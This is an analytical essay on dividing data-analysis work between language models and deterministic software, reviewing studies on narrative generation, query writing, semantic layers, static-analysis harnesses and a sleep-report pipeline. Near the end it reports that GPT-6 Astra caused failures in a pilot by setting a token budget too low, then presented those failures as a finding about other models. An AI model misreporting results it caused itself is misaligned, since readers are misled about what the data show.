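This is good evidence for computing such things in advance, at least with a model of that size. But the trend scores are less reliable than they look. In a later sample of narratives written with the most help, all 158 apparent failures on trends occurred because the model recorded the change under a different label, so some of the failures with raw values may have the same cause.

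Kim and colleagues next had another model, Claude Opus 5, judge 400 pairs of narratives. Both narratives in a pair came from the condition with the most help, but one also described similar periods in the past. In 399 of 400 cases (99.75%), with or without the history, the judge correctly identified from the text alone whether the measure in question had become more or less important. But it gave the narratives only about 2 out of 5 for synthesis, which measured how well they combined the evidence into an interpretation without going beyond it. Kim and colleagues suggest that tying the writing model to the evidence may limit its ability to synthesize.

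The experiment can't establish that, because the judge never scored an unrestricted narrative. The scores also hardly vary. The published means and standard deviations imply that 389 of the 400 narratives without history and 397 of those with history received a score of 2. The cause could be the restriction, but it could equally be the required output format, the scoring guide or the language model's ordinary writing.

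Ten lay readers each compared two pairs of narratives and gave those with history an average of 3.62 out of 5, compared with 3.16 for those without. They were responding to the added information rather than to the model's interpretation, because software had selected the historical periods and computed what happened in them. The history was also a poor guide to future returns. In validation tests, returns after the selected periods missed the actual return by an average of 4.00 percentage points, compared with 4.04 for periods chosen at random. Kim and colleagues offer the history as context rather than as a forecast, and readers can evidently find it useful even though it has almost no predictive value.

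*Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) did include unrestricted narratives. The paper's system explains what an AI agent, a language model that uses tools over many steps, did to answer a question. A model first reads the agent's log and proposes what the agent treated as settled at each step and what evidence it had. Software discards any proposal that doesn't point to a suitable log entry, then identifies where the agent's behaviour doesn't match its evidence. A model then puts the resulting structured report into words and must not add anything.

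The researchers compared this with two alternatives. In one, a model wrote the whole structured report in a single attempt, and the same restricted narrator put it into words. In the other, a model explained the raw log directly. Human ratings covered 32 logs from 12 questions:

| How the narrative was made | Positive ratings for overall quality |
| --- | --- |
| Checked report, restricted narrator | 97% |
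| Report written by a model in one attempt, restricted narrator | 55% |
| Model explains the raw log | 31% |

Readers who could compare the narratives with what had happened judged their overall quality, meaning how satisfactory each was as an explanation. In 26 direct comparisons, they rated the restricted narrative from the checked report above the unrestricted one 22 times and equal to it four times. They rated 73% of the unrestricted narratives positively for completeness but judged 46% of them unfaithful to the log.

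However, the unrestricted model had a much harder task. Some logs were too long for it to process, and it produced no narrative for 99 of the 548 logs in the full set, even with 20 attempts at each. Both narrators used the same small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but the restricted one received a digest that already contained most of the inferences, some of them made by a model. This result supports checking inferences before the writing starts, which is different from forbidding them.

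Neither experiment gave a model a checked record and let it interpret the record freely. Comparing such a model with one restricted to narrating the same record would measure the loss caused by the restriction itself.

### The BabyTalk trial

An older trial measured decisions instead of ratings. It tested BT-45, a Babytalk system that used rules to summarise about 45 minutes of a baby's intensive-care record. Reiter, Gatt and colleagues describe how 35 doctors and nurses used its texts, summaries by human writers, and graphs in *The Importance of Narrative and Other Lessons from an Evaluation* (2008). Van der Meulen, Logie and colleagues cover the same trial in more detail in *When a Graph is Poorer than 100 Words*.

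Each participant saw 24 scenarios, eight in each format, and had three minutes per scenario to choose from 18 possible actions. The score was the proportion of appropriate actions they chose minus the proportion of inappropriate ones. The average score was 0.39 with human summaries, 0.34 with BT-45 and 0.33 with graphs. The last two did not differ significantly.

The human writers were told not to include explicit medical interpretation, so stated diagnoses are unlikely to explain their advantage. But they chose and connected events differently from BT-45. For example, BT-45 gave a core temperature of 36.4 and described the baby's toe temperature (T2) separately, while a human wrote "He is warm centrally but T2 drifts down". The human gave no diagnosis but had decided that 36.4 counts as warm and that the contrast was worth mentioning.

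However, BT-45 and the human writers mentioned quite different events, with an average overlap of 0.21 on a scale where 1 means identical. BT-45's texts also didn't do better relative to the human ones when the two had more events in common. There was no single correct selection of events to copy, so comparing a report's content with an expert's version is a doubtful way to check judgements of importance.

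BT-45 did about as well as the human writers in scenarios built around five of the eight main actions. It did much worse when the right response was to adjust the monitoring equipment, scoring 0.22 against their 0.59. Its rules gave sensor faults low medical importance, so its texts tended to leave them out, even though staff needed to know about them in those cases. Reiter and colleagues saw no easy fix, because leaving out the faults would have been right when a baby needed treatment. The program would first have had to work out whether the problem lay with the baby or the sensor, and they were unsure whether it could or should do that.

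## Designs in which the model chooses the analysis and a program runs it

BT-45 could only compute what its developers had thought of before the trial. A language model can decide what to compute after it has seen the question, then write a short program, have a computer run it and report the answer. This is a middle position in the dispute, because the model chooses the analysis but software computes the numbers.

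The approach goes back to program-aided language models and program-of-thoughts prompting, two methods introduced in papers from 2022 and 2023. Models at the time often set up a calculation correctly but got the arithmetic wrong. Both methods had the model write its reasoning as code and left the calculation to an interpreter, the ordinary software that runs code.

### From a question to a sentence

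Suppose the hospital keeps a table with one row per incident, listing the ward, the date, the type of incident and whether it caused an injury. The manager asks whether ward A had fewer falls in 2025 than in 2024.

1. The model reads the question and a description of the table's columns.
2. It writes a query, which is an instruction to a database. This one counts the rows for ward A with the type "fall", separately for each year.
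3. The database runs the query.
4. The database returns 15 and 12.
5. The model writes, "Yes. Ward A had 12 falls in 2025, down from 15 in 2024."

Many systems repeat steps 2 to 4 so that the model can fix a query that crashed or follow up on a surprising result. The two counts are the evidence record, which in this design doesn't exist until the model writes a query for it. The last step is the same task a narrating model performs, so the model can still add "sharply" or attribute the change to hourly rounds.

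Having a program run the query guarantees correct arithmetic, but the model can still choose the wrong thing to count. Suppose the model adds a condition in step 2, so that the query counts only falls that caused an injury. If 3 of the 15 falls in 2024 and 4 of the 12 in 2025 caused an injury, the database returns 3 and 4, and the model writes, "No. Falls in ward A rose from 3 to 4." The sentence matches the database output, but the answer is wrong because total falls dropped from 15 to 12. The query ran without an error, so the software gives no warning. The model might detect an odd result, but models sometimes defer to wrong output from a tool.

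This is an upstream error made by the model rather than a developer. The model writes a new specification for every question, so premise 2, that the results answer the reader's question, must be checked each time.

### The wearable-data agent

*Transforming Wearable Data into Personal Health Insights using Large Language Model Agents* (Merrill, Paruchuri and colleagues, 2024) tested the loop on data from fitness trackers. The agent plans the next step, writes Python code or searches the web, and reads what came back, repeating this as often as it needs to. A question such as "Do I get better sleep after exercising?" requires several steps, because the agent has to check which data exist, choose a measure of sleep and find the days with exercise.

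The researchers used 4,000 questions with one right answer each, such as how many of the last seven days had more than 5,000 steps. The same model, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, answered them in three ways:

| How the model answered | Correct |
| --- | --- |
| Read the data as text and worked out the answer | 22% |
| Wrote code in a single attempt | 74% |
| Wrote code, read the result and continued if necessary | 84% |

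Most of the gain came from running code at all. The 22% comes from an old model and is probably a poor guide to current ones. The 16% that the agent still got wrong is more informative. Python did the arithmetic, so most of those errors must have come from elsewhere in the loop, such as code that crashed or used the wrong dates.

These questions also left the agent little to choose, because two experts had written templates that fixed the measure, the period and the calculation, and software filled in the templates. The 84% therefore measures how well the agent turned a precise request into code, which is easier than deciding what to compute.

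A smaller set of 172 open-ended questions, such as "What is my fitness like?", comes closer to testing that decision. Human raters gave the agent's reasoning an average of 68 out of 100, compared with 52 for code written in a single attempt. The gain was largest for general health knowledge and comparisons with other people, where the agent could search the web. There was no gain for questions about a user's own averages and records, so some of the improvement probably came from web searches rather than better analysis.

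The raters' standards are another reason for caution. In interviews, they said they counted an answer as personalised if it contained numbers from the user's data, so they could count an answer that gave an exact number for the wrong quantity.

### Writing the plan in English first

*The anatomy of a personal health agent* (Heydari, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that separates choosing the analysis from writing the code. If a user asks, "Am I getting more fit?", a model first writes a plan in ordinary English. The plan states which measures will represent fitness (perhaps average daily steps and resting heart rate), the period, the treatment of missing data and the statistical test. The model then writes code to carry out the plan.

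A ward manager who has never seen a database query could read "count the falls that caused an injury" in such a plan and object to it.

The plans scored 75.6% on criteria from data scientists, compared with 53.7% for plans from the same family of models, Gemini 2, without this design. A language model scored the plans, after the researchers had checked its scoring against human experts. The largest gain was in checking whether the user had enough data for the analysis, which rose from 5.3% to 66.5%. The choice of statistical tests did not improve significantly, but the ordinary model already chose them well.

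For the second stage, experts wrote 173 tests for code that carried out 25 fixed plans. The agent's code passed 75.5% of them at the first attempt and 79.0% after up to five rounds of correction. A new round starts when the code crashes, so this loop can't be expected to catch code that runs but computes the wrong thing. The tests also didn't evaluate the plans, so a bad plan would add errors beyond those measured.

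### Predefined metrics for database queries

People can also narrow the model's choice by defining each term in advance. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) defines a semantic layer as a mapping from the terms people use to the tables in a database. The layer also contains standard definitions of metrics and restricts how a query may combine and filter the data. The hospital's layer could define "falls" as all incidents of that type, with or without injury.

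*Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (Rumiantsau and Fokeev, 2026) measured how much such definitions help. Three models answered questions about a retail database, once with only a description of its tables and once with a short document of definitions and conventions added. On the 99 questions that could be scored, the models answered 45.5% to 50.5% correctly without the document and 67.7% to 68.7% with it.

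Many of the errors were exact numbers for the wrong quantity. One table listed the stock in each shop every day, and models often added up all the days, which gave about a thousand times the real stock. They also took "last quarter" to mean the quarter before today and got no rows, because the data ended in 2009.

Rumiantsau and Fokeev work for Cube, which sells semantic layers. They deliberately included questions that depended on conventions the document explained, so the gain could be much smaller on other questions. Depending on the model, the document fixed 22 to 30 answers and made 4 to 8 correct answers wrong. But three models from two companies ended up within one percentage point of each other, which suggests that they had mostly lacked the same information rather than the ability to use it. This fits Onderková's argument about missing premises.

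The models could ignore the document. *GROUND* (Pillai, 2026) describes a system that enforces the definitions. Software inspects each query before the database runs it. If the query leaves out a required filter or counts the lines of a repair order as separate orders, the software sends the model a list of faults. The model can revise the query up to three times or decline to answer.

In Pillai's main experiment, no faults of the measured kinds remained, but the same checks that corrected the queries also scored them, which makes the result less impressive. In Pillai's comparison, a model with exact definitions but no enforcement broke the rules on who may see which data in 35% to 47% of questions. Nobody had given that model the access rules, so the comparison can't show that enforcing a rule works better than stating it.

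Even the strongest model still sometimes failed to recognise that a metric had no definition, or failed to ask what the user meant. If the hospital defines both "falls" and "falls with an injury", a query for either one will pass every check, because software can verify that the model applied a definition correctly but not that the manager had that definition in mind.

Definitions also limit which questions the system can answer. dbt Labs' *LLM Semantic Layer Benchmark* has 11 questions about an insurance database, and three of them require combinations of tables that the company's semantic layer can't express. According to dbt Labs' *Historical Comparison (2023 vs 2026)*, the layer scores 0% on those three with every model, old or new, unless somebody extends it.

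*Semantic Layer vs. Text-to-SQL* (Ganz and Perigaud, 2026) concludes that free queries and predefined metrics both work but "fail in very different ways". According to Rumiantsau and Fokeev's summary of that benchmark, predefined metrics (the semantic layer) typically failed by producing a refusal, while free queries failed by producing wrong numbers presented with confidence. A refusal is often better for a hospital, because the manager at least knows that the answer is missing.

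### Rules that the model writes in advance

A model can also finish its work before the system receives any new data, as one did when it wrote the rules for Warczyński and colleagues. Those rules only put facts into words, but a model could write analysis code in the same way. For example, it could write the function that compares two years of falls, a programmer could read it, and every later report would use the same code.

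The human evaluation also included BART, a smaller neural network that the researchers trained on the same data. It produced major hallucinations in 33% of the examples, compared with 13% for the rules.

The automatic test for new rules was loose and may have missed some of their errors. Software accepted a rule if its output was within about five single-character edits of the example sentence. "Rose" and "fell" are four edits apart, so a rule that reversed the direction of a change could have passed.

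A typical rule had only five lines, and the longest had 51, so a programmer could read any of them. Reading all of them would be much harder, because the model added about 110,000 rules to those from the original examples, to cover combinations of facts that the examples did not. The additions barely changed the automatic scores. A hospital that wanted people to inspect its rules would do better with a few dozen than with a hundred thousand, even if the system could then handle fewer cases.

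### When the data are words

The designs so far use data that are already in a table. Often somebody has to turn language into data first, and fixed rules are bad at that. An incident report may say "found patient on floor beside bed" without using the word "fall". A model could decide which reports describe falls, and software could count them.

In *Agentic Cognitive Profiling*, Kang, Li and colleagues (2026) divide the work of screening for Alzheimer's disease between language models and small programs with fixed rules. Older people in Hong Kong took standard tests in Cantonese, such as naming animals or recalling a list of 16 words after ten minutes. A language model interprets the transcript of each answer. When somebody lists animals, for example, it decides which words are animals and removes repetitions. The programs then count and score the answers. A second model reviews the result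 and can send it back for correction.

The researchers compared the scores with those that people had given, and then removed the functions or the reviewing model in turn:

| Task | Full system | No reviewing model | No functions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recalling words after ten minutes | 94.1% | 94.1% | 27.9% |
| Explaining what two things have in common | 82.3% | 64.7% | 67.6% |
| Average of the six tasks without word lists | 90.5% | 85.5% | 79.2% |

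The figures are the share of scores that exactly matched the human ones. Without functions, the model's count of recalled words was off by more than two on average. The model, Qwen3-8B, is small, and a larger one would probably count better. The test group had only 68 people. *Think Fast, Talk Smart* makes a similar comparison for written sleep reports.

The reviewing model made no difference to word recall but a large difference to the task about common features, which depends more on judgement. One person answered that a train and a bicycle "both can move", which the model accepted but the human assessor considered too general. A function can add up the points for such answers, but it can't determine whether this one deserves a point.

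In the hospital, too, a count of 12 falls would depend on the model's judgement of every report, and adding up those judgements correctly would not fix any that were wrong. But the manager could read the 12 reports to check whether each one describes a fall, which is much easier than finding an error in a query.

### When a program keeps the final decision

The strictest of these designs comes from software security. Static analysers, which are programs that look for possible errors in source code without running it, produce many false alarms that developers would like a language model to discard. Discarding a warning is a strong claim because it implies that the error can never happen, whereas a single case in which the error happens is enough to confirm a bug.

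In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) therefore leave that decision to a second, more precise analyser. It can't handle the whole Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, so a language model builds a small program, called a harness, around the suspicious code. The harness recreates the conditions under which that code normally runs. The analyser then works out every value that could occur in the harness. The system, EVIDENT, discards the warning only if the analyser proves that the error is impossible in the harness.

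The harness can be wrong in the same way as the query about injuries. In one real bug, audio software checked only that a number was at most 16 before using it to fill a list with 16 places, so very large negative numbers passed. When the software copied −(2³² − 17) into a variable with half as many bits, the number became 17, and the software wrote past the end of the list. A model could easily assume that the input is between 0 and 16 and write the harness accordingly. The analyser would then correctly prove that the harness is safe, and the system would discard a warning about a real bug.

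Li and colleagues prevent this by not letting the model choose input values. Every relevant number in the harness must be free to take any value its type allows. Software then checks whether the harness narrows the inputs later, and whether the analysis reaches the suspicious operation and the steps leading to it.

They tested the design on 200 warnings about Android software, of which 40 were confirmed bugs and 160 were false alarms. They also loosened the restrictions to see which ones mattered. These are the results with GPT-5.5:

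| Input values in the harness | Checks on the harness | Final decision | Bugs discarded | False alarms discarded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chosen by the model | No | Analyser | 9 | 116 |
| All possible values | No | Analyser | 1 | 99 |
| All possible values | Yes | Model | 4 | 98 |
| All possible values | Yes | Analyser | 0 | 102 |

When the model made the final decision, it discarded four real bugs despite having the analyser's output. In three of those cases, it reasoned wrongly about how the programming language C handles whole numbers. Letting the model choose the analyser's inputs lost more than twice as many real bugs, even though the analyser still made the final decision. Having software make the final decision does little good if the model can change the software's inputs without anyone noticing.

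Systems in which a model judged the warnings itself discarded between 4 and 18 of the 40 bugs, depending on the system and the model. With GPT-5.5, these systems were more accurate than EVIDENT (73.0% to 76.5%, compared with 71.0%) because they discarded more false alarms. But accuracy gives a missed bug and an unnecessary warning equal weight. Compared with the most accurate of these systems, EVIDENT left 25 more false alarms for people to read and kept 14 more bugs. Fewer than two extra warnings per bug seems an excellent trade for security software.

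EVIDENT discarded no confirmed bugs with any of the four models that Li and colleagues tried, but the test included only 40 such bugs. A system that discards 7% of bugs would have about a one in twenty chance of keeping all 40. The researchers also developed their checks on the same 200 warnings they used in the test, though with harnesses from a different model, so new warnings could lead to mistakes that the checks don't cover.

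A hospital would face a similar decision if its system left out increases in patient falls that are probably due to chance. The model could find the relevant data, and a statistical test could be used to decide which increases to leave out. But the model shouldn't choose which months to include, because leaving out one bad month could make a real problem look like chance.

### Who chooses and what people can inspect

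The designs give the model different choices, and they leave people different things to look at:

| Design | What the model chooses | What software computes | Who decides the result | What a person can inspect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code for each question (Merrill and colleagues) | The measure, period and calculation | The numbers | The model, after reading the output | The code |
| Plan, then code (Heydari and colleagues) | The same, but in English first | The numbers | The model, after reading the output | The plan and the code |
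| Enforced definitions (Pillai) | The metric that fits the question | The metric, and whether the query follows the rules | Software accepts or rejects the query | The definitions and each query |
| Rules in advance (Warczyński and colleagues) | The rules, before the system runs | The text | The rules | The rules |
| Scoring functions (Kang and colleagues) | What each answer means | Counts, scores and comparisons with norms | Functions, using the model's reading | Each judgement beside the person's words |
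| Analyser (Li and colleagues) | The context of the suspicious code | Every value that could occur | The analyser | The harness and the results of the checks |

The table shows how much work inspection would take, but it is not a ranking, because the researchers gave their systems very different tasks. People can review definitions and rules once and rely on them until something changes. Plans and queries are new for every question, so either somebody reads them each time or the hospital accepts that some wrong ones will get through. The ward manager can judge a plan in English or a pile of incident reports, but would need a programmer for most of the rest.

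A simpler safeguard for the manager's original question is to return the definitions and filters used with every answer, as Pillai's system does. Software can copy these straight from the query, so the model can't leave them out. The manager would then have read "Falls with an injury in ward A rose from 3 to 4" and could have seen at once that it answered a different question.

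## What happens to accuracy when the model takes over a step of the analysis

Those systems do such different jobs that comparing them can't show which steps a model should leave to code. A cleaner test keeps the system and data the same and gives the model one step at a time. Cheng, Han and Sun ran this test in *Think Fast, Talk Smart*, using short reports about people's sleep. All three work for Eight Sleep, a company that sells sleep-tracking mattress covers.

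### How the sleep report works

The system takes one person's data for one night and produces a title, a main finding, a suggestion and some possible explanations. Code carries out four steps before the model writes anything:

- Comparison sets each measurement against the same person's recent nights.
- Ranking applies a fixed rule to select the measurement that the report will be about.
- Attribution decides which explanations the report may offer. The data include tags such as alcohol and stress, and the code lets a tag through only if the logged evidence for it is above a threshold.
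- The handoff packs the selected facts into a compact evidence record for the model.

On one night in February 2026, a user's heart-rate variability (HRV), the variation in time between heartbeats, was 34.2 milliseconds. The code compared this with the user's baseline of 41.3, computed a 17% drop and selected that drop as the finding. It also passed on tags including alcohol, stress and fever. Anthropic's model Sonnet 4.6 wrote, "Your HRV dropped to 34 ms, down 17% from your baseline," and suggested ten minutes of muscle relaxation.

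The facts the paper prints for that night contain no advice, so the suggestion probably came from the model. If so, the model does more than narrate even when code performs all four steps. The experiment didn't measure the quality of the suggestions, so it can't show whether relaxation exercises are good advice for someone who may have a fever.

### Four measures of error

Software calculated four error rates from the finished reports:

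| Measure | What counts as an error | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Schema error | The report breaks the required format | Closing brackets and whole fields are missing |
| Numeric error | The source data contradict a number or don't support it | "Down 1h 38m from your average", when the drop was 1h 9m |
| Selection error | The report is about a different measurement from the one the rule selects | It covers how long the user slept instead of how long they took to fall asleep |
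| Attribution error | The report offers an explanation that the evidence doesn't permit | It mentions late caffeine without enough logged evidence |

Numeric error is the share of all numbers in the reports that are wrong, while the other three measures are shares of reports. Reports without numbers don't count towards numeric error, so writing "you slept badly" can't increase a model's numeric error.

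The numeric error in the example could have two causes. The user slept for 5 hours 47 minutes, and the average was 6 hours 56 minutes. The model's figure would be right if the average were 7 hours 25 minutes. The model may have subtracted badly, or it may have subtracted correctly after averaging the wrong nights. Better arithmetic would fix only the first problem.

### Replacing one step at a time

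The researchers used 280 nights from 20 users. They tested six models: GPT-5 nano, GPT-4o mini, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B from OpenAI, and Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 from Anthropic.

In a method called layer replacement, a model produces the output of one step in the same structured form the code would have used. Code still carries out the other steps, and a second call to the model writes the report. If the model takes over ranking, for example, it receives correct comparisons and only has to choose among them. This is a fairer test than deleting the step, because a model given no ranking would have to work it out while writing the report.

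The researchers also had the models do everything in a single call. One version of the prompt contained the raw data and the rules. The other added tables of the measurements, example reports, and more explicit instructions about selection and numbers.

These are the averages for the six models, each with equal weight:

| What the model does besides writing | Numeric error | Selection error | Attribution error |
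| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None of the four steps | 0.7% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Comparison | 16.9% | 41.3% | 7.3% |
| Ranking | 1.2% | 65.8% | 8.7% |
| Attribution | 1.5% | 2.5% | 24.5% |
| Handoff | 4.8% | 1.2% | 10.7% |
| Everything, with rules | 24.5% | 80.2% | 11.2% |
| Everything, with rules and examples | 23.8% | 68.6% | 2.0% |

The full pipeline did best on all three measures. Its numeric error was at most 2.0% with any model. GPT-5 nano, the cheapest model, and Sonnet 4.6, the most expensive, both got 0.4% of their numbers wrong, but a report from GPT-5 nano cost about a fortieth as much.

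In the paper's detailed results, the single-call version with examples was slightly cheaper than the pipeline for all six models, although the abstract describes the pipeline as cheaper than both single-call versions. With Sonnet 4.6, the version with examples cost 1.9 cents a night and the pipeline cost 2.2 cents. The pipeline's advantage over that version is accuracy, but somebody has to write and maintain its rules.

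Adding examples to the prompt affected numeric error differently across models. GPT-5 nano's error fell from 54.2% to 3.4%, while GPT-OSS-20B's rose from 15.5% to 38.9%. The average barely changed, but a developer who tested the new prompt on only one model could have concluded that it greatly improved accuracy or greatly reduced it.

### When the model compares

Letting the model compare measurements raised numeric error from 0.7% to 16.9%, most of the way to the rate for a model that does everything. More expensive models weren't reliably more accurate. GPT-OSS-20B had the lowest error rate in this condition, at 6.6%, while Haiku 4.5, which cost several times as much, had the highest, at 26.7%.

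Selection error rose to 41.3% even though code still did the ranking. The code applied its rule correctly, but the comparisons it ranked were wrong. Suppose a hospital's software reports the ward with the largest percentage rise in patient falls, which is ward B at 30%. If a model writes ward C's 15% as 51%, the software will pick ward C instead.

A rule that selects large changes will tend to pick comparisons that the model exaggerated, so a ranking step can make errors more visible in the report than in the full set of comparisons. The experiment can't show how often this happened, because numeric error covers only the numbers that reached the text.

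The model made these comparisons in one call, without writing and running code. The 16.9% is therefore a good reason not to have such models calculate unaided, but it isn't evidence against designs in which the model chooses a calculation and a program runs it.

### When the model ranks

Selection error rose to 65.8% when the model did the ranking, even though it had the correct comparisons and the rule. The night in February had nine measurements. If those were the candidates, a random choice would disagree with the rule 89% of the time, so the models did only a little better than chance.

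All six models did about equally badly, with error rates from 62.5% to 71.8%. If the problem were mainly a lack of ability, the strongest models should have made fewer errors. The cause is more likely something the models had in common, such as a written rule that was less precise than the code. For example, if the prompt didn't make clear how to break ties, every model would have had to guess. The paper doesn't report whether the models chose the same measurements as one another, which would help test this explanation.

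The full pipeline's 0% selection error is also less impressive than it looks, because the code that ranks the measurements also defines the right answer. The pipeline could make an error only if the writing model ignored the code's selection. Matching the rule doesn't make a selection useful to the reader, and the researchers describe selection error as disagreement with the product's rule rather than with what matters for health.

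So the result is strong evidence that a company that already has a rule it wants to follow should run the rule instead of describing it to a model. But people who want a model to judge importance usually want this because they think no rule captures what readers need, and the experiment didn't test how well a model judges importance without a rule to imitate.

### Why Sonnet made more unsupported attributions

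The results for attribution are stranger. When the models took over this step, the more expensive ones mostly did worse:

| Model, from cheapest to most expensive | Attribution error when it attributes | Average in the other replacement conditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 nano | 10.3% | 9.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 21.1% | 9.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 17.1% | 8.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 22.1% | 10.2% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 32.8% | 8.4% |
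| Sonnet 4.6 | 43.6% | 8.9% |

In the conditions in the last column, code handled attribution, but about 9% of the reports still contained unsupported explanations. That column also includes the replacement of a component that the paper calls the reference report. Something about the two-call versions seems to have caused attribution errors whichever step the model took over. GPT-5 nano's 10.3% is therefore roughly what it would have had without taking over attribution, while taking it over added about 35 percentage points for Sonnet.

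Sonnet could evidently avoid unsupported explanations. When it did the whole job in one call, its attribution error was 1.1% with the rules and 0.7% with both rules and examples. When attribution became a separate task, the error rose to 44%.

One plausible reason is that a model asked specifically for explanations will try to produce some, while a model writing a whole report can leave them out. A stronger model may produce more explanations because it has more information about what disturbs sleep. That would raise its error rate, since a single unsupported explanation makes the whole report count as an error. If each explanation had a 10% chance of being unsupported, independently of the others, a report with one explanation would fail 10% of the time and a report with five would fail 41% of the time.

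Some of Sonnet's extra explanations may also have been true. A user might have slept badly because of alcohol on a night when the logged evidence fell just short of the threshold. The report would then be correct about the user even though it went beyond the record. Cheng, Han and Sun measured whether the models followed the product's policy on attribution, which they note is different from biological causality.

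If Sonnet wrote longer lists, limiting each report to one explanation might remove much of the problem, but if its explanations were often true, the threshold may be too strict. The paper doesn't say how many explanations each report contained or check the rejected ones against anything outside the record, so we can't tell from its data which was the case.

In either case, a developer can't assume that a better model will follow the policy more closely, or that a model that follows it in whole reports will also follow it when given one step on its own. If a hospital asks a model to "list the causes of the drop in ward A", the model may well list hourly rounds, even if it wouldn't have mentioned them in an ordinary monthly report.

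### When the model prepares the facts

In the handoff condition, code made all the comparisons, chose the finding and approved the explanations. The model only had to put these results into a compact record, which was used in a second call to write the report. Numeric error still rose to 4.8%, about seven times the rate for the full pipeline.

Attribution error rose to 10.7%, which the researchers also take as evidence that the handoff matters. This is weak evidence, because attribution error was nearly as high when the model took over ranking and the code prepared the explanations. Numeric error is better evidence, because it was between 1.2% and 1.5% when the model ranked or attributed, so the extra call alone doesn't account for 4.8%.

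If developers put a model between the pipeline and the writer, perhaps to shorten a long evidence record, the model may change a number each time it copies facts from one structured form to another, even though copying seems simple. Software can do the copying without that risk.

### How errors add up over a report

An error rate per number can sound acceptable until a report contains many numbers. If each number is wrong with probability e, and the errors are independent, then all n numbers are right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. Applied to the rates from the experiment, this gives the following chances of a report without a single wrong number:

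| Numbers in the report | Full pipeline (0.7%) | Model does the handoff (4.8%) | Model compares (16.9%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 99% | 91% | 69% |
| 10 | 93% | 61% | 16% |
| 30 | 81% | 23% | 0.4% |

The main finding in the February sleep report had two numbers, so the first row is closest to the actual product. A monthly report on a whole hospital could easily have 30, and even the full pipeline would then get at least one wrong about one month in five.

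The errors are unlikely to be independent, though. If a model uses the wrong average, it will probably get both the change and the percentage wrong, so errors cluster in some reports. With 16.9% of numbers wrong, the share of ten-number reports with no errors could be anywhere from zero, if every report had at least one error, to 83%, if every number in the bad reports were wrong.

At an error rate of 0.7%, the corresponding range is only 93% to 99.3%, so a developer hardly needs to know whether errors cluster. A developer with a high error rate can't say much about whole reports without knowing this.

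The average also hides large differences between models. If errors were independent, GPT-OSS-20B would get ten numbers all right 51% of the time when doing the comparisons itself, while Haiku 4.5 would do so 4% of the time.

Evaluators can measure how much errors cluster by scoring the same answers in two ways. *Data Analysis in the Wild* (2026), a test of how models handle messy real data, does this for multi-part questions. One score gives credit for each correct part, and the other only if every part is correct. Suppose a model gets 90% of the parts right on ten-part questions. If it gets about 35% of the questions entirely right, its errors look independent, and if that figure is close to 90%, they cluster heavily.

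### How far the sleep results apply

The researchers who built the pipeline also wrote the prompts it was compared with. Even if they didn't try to make the prompts fail, people who have spent months on a set of rules are likely to express them better in code than in a prompt. An independent team that wanted the single-call version to outperform the pipeline might have found better wording, especially for the ranking rule.

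The 280 nights also came from only 20 people, and nights from the same person tend to be alike. This hardly matters for a difference as large as 0.7% against 16.9%, but it does for small ones, such as the gap in attribution error between the comparison and handoff conditions.

Cheng, Han and Sun expect the same split to work for laboratory results, vital signs and chronic disease reports, where the data have a fixed structure and the same analysis recurs, but they haven't tested it there. They think diagnosis and treatment planning may need a different split. They also suggest using AI agents to help people build and audit a pipeline before it goes into service, which would still use the models' judgement, but at a stage when people can inspect it.

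The most obvious limit is the choice of models. GPT-4o mini dates from 2024, and companies have since released much stronger models than Sonnet 4.6. After early access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, Mollick (2026) writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that its unevenness "is no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". That is one experienced user's impression rather than an error rate, but it gives reason to doubt that a current model would get 16.9% of comparisons wrong.

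Repeating the experiment would be cheap for anyone with suitable data. All 280 nights of Sonnet's attribution condition cost about $17 to run.

### What the strongest models find hard

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has tested newer models on its own work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks, including writing short research reports, building interactive data tools and designing experiments. Each model received about as much context as a new employee, and its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task, without help.

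In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch AI applies to its employees. The models were better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that required judgement. Epoch AI dropped a basic charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually made an acceptable chart on the first try, and the company now partly automates that work.

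A model can draw a wrong conclusion from a correct number. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget, the limit on how much text they could process or produce, too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, although its own setting had caused them.

Every number in such a report could match the data, so a check for numeric error would pass it. A rule that selects the largest change would pass it too. Somebody has to notice that the result is due more to how the data were collected than to the wards themselves.

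In November, Epoch AI published results for newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models met the standard for employees, not even the two that scored highest on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results.

Mantell and Stewart report that in October, models fell short of the standards Epoch AI has for its own employees on tasks that included interpreting results. This is better evidence about how well models judge importance than the selection errors in the sleep experiment, because a model could meet Epoch AI's standards without reproducing a formula. But these are one organisation's standards, and interpreting a research project is much harder than choosing among nine measurements of one night's sleep, so a model that fails at the first might still do the second well.

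Epoch AI has already handed part of its charting work to a model, and other tasks may follow as models improve. Anyone who keeps a step in code only because models are bad at it will probably have to revisit that decision. That reason is weakest for judgements with no agreed rule, because code has no special advantage there once models are good enough. Models' ability matters less for comparisons, which software can already compute correctly with very little processing.

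### What data-analysis benchmarks can add

Some benchmarks try to separate calculation from interpretation. *StatABench* (2026) has 404 questions with known answers on 18 statistical topics, and gives models 35 statistical functions to call. A separate part covers open-ended analysis. A high score on the questions with known answers would show that a model can choose and run a suitable test, but a ward manager also needs the model to recognise which result deserves attention.

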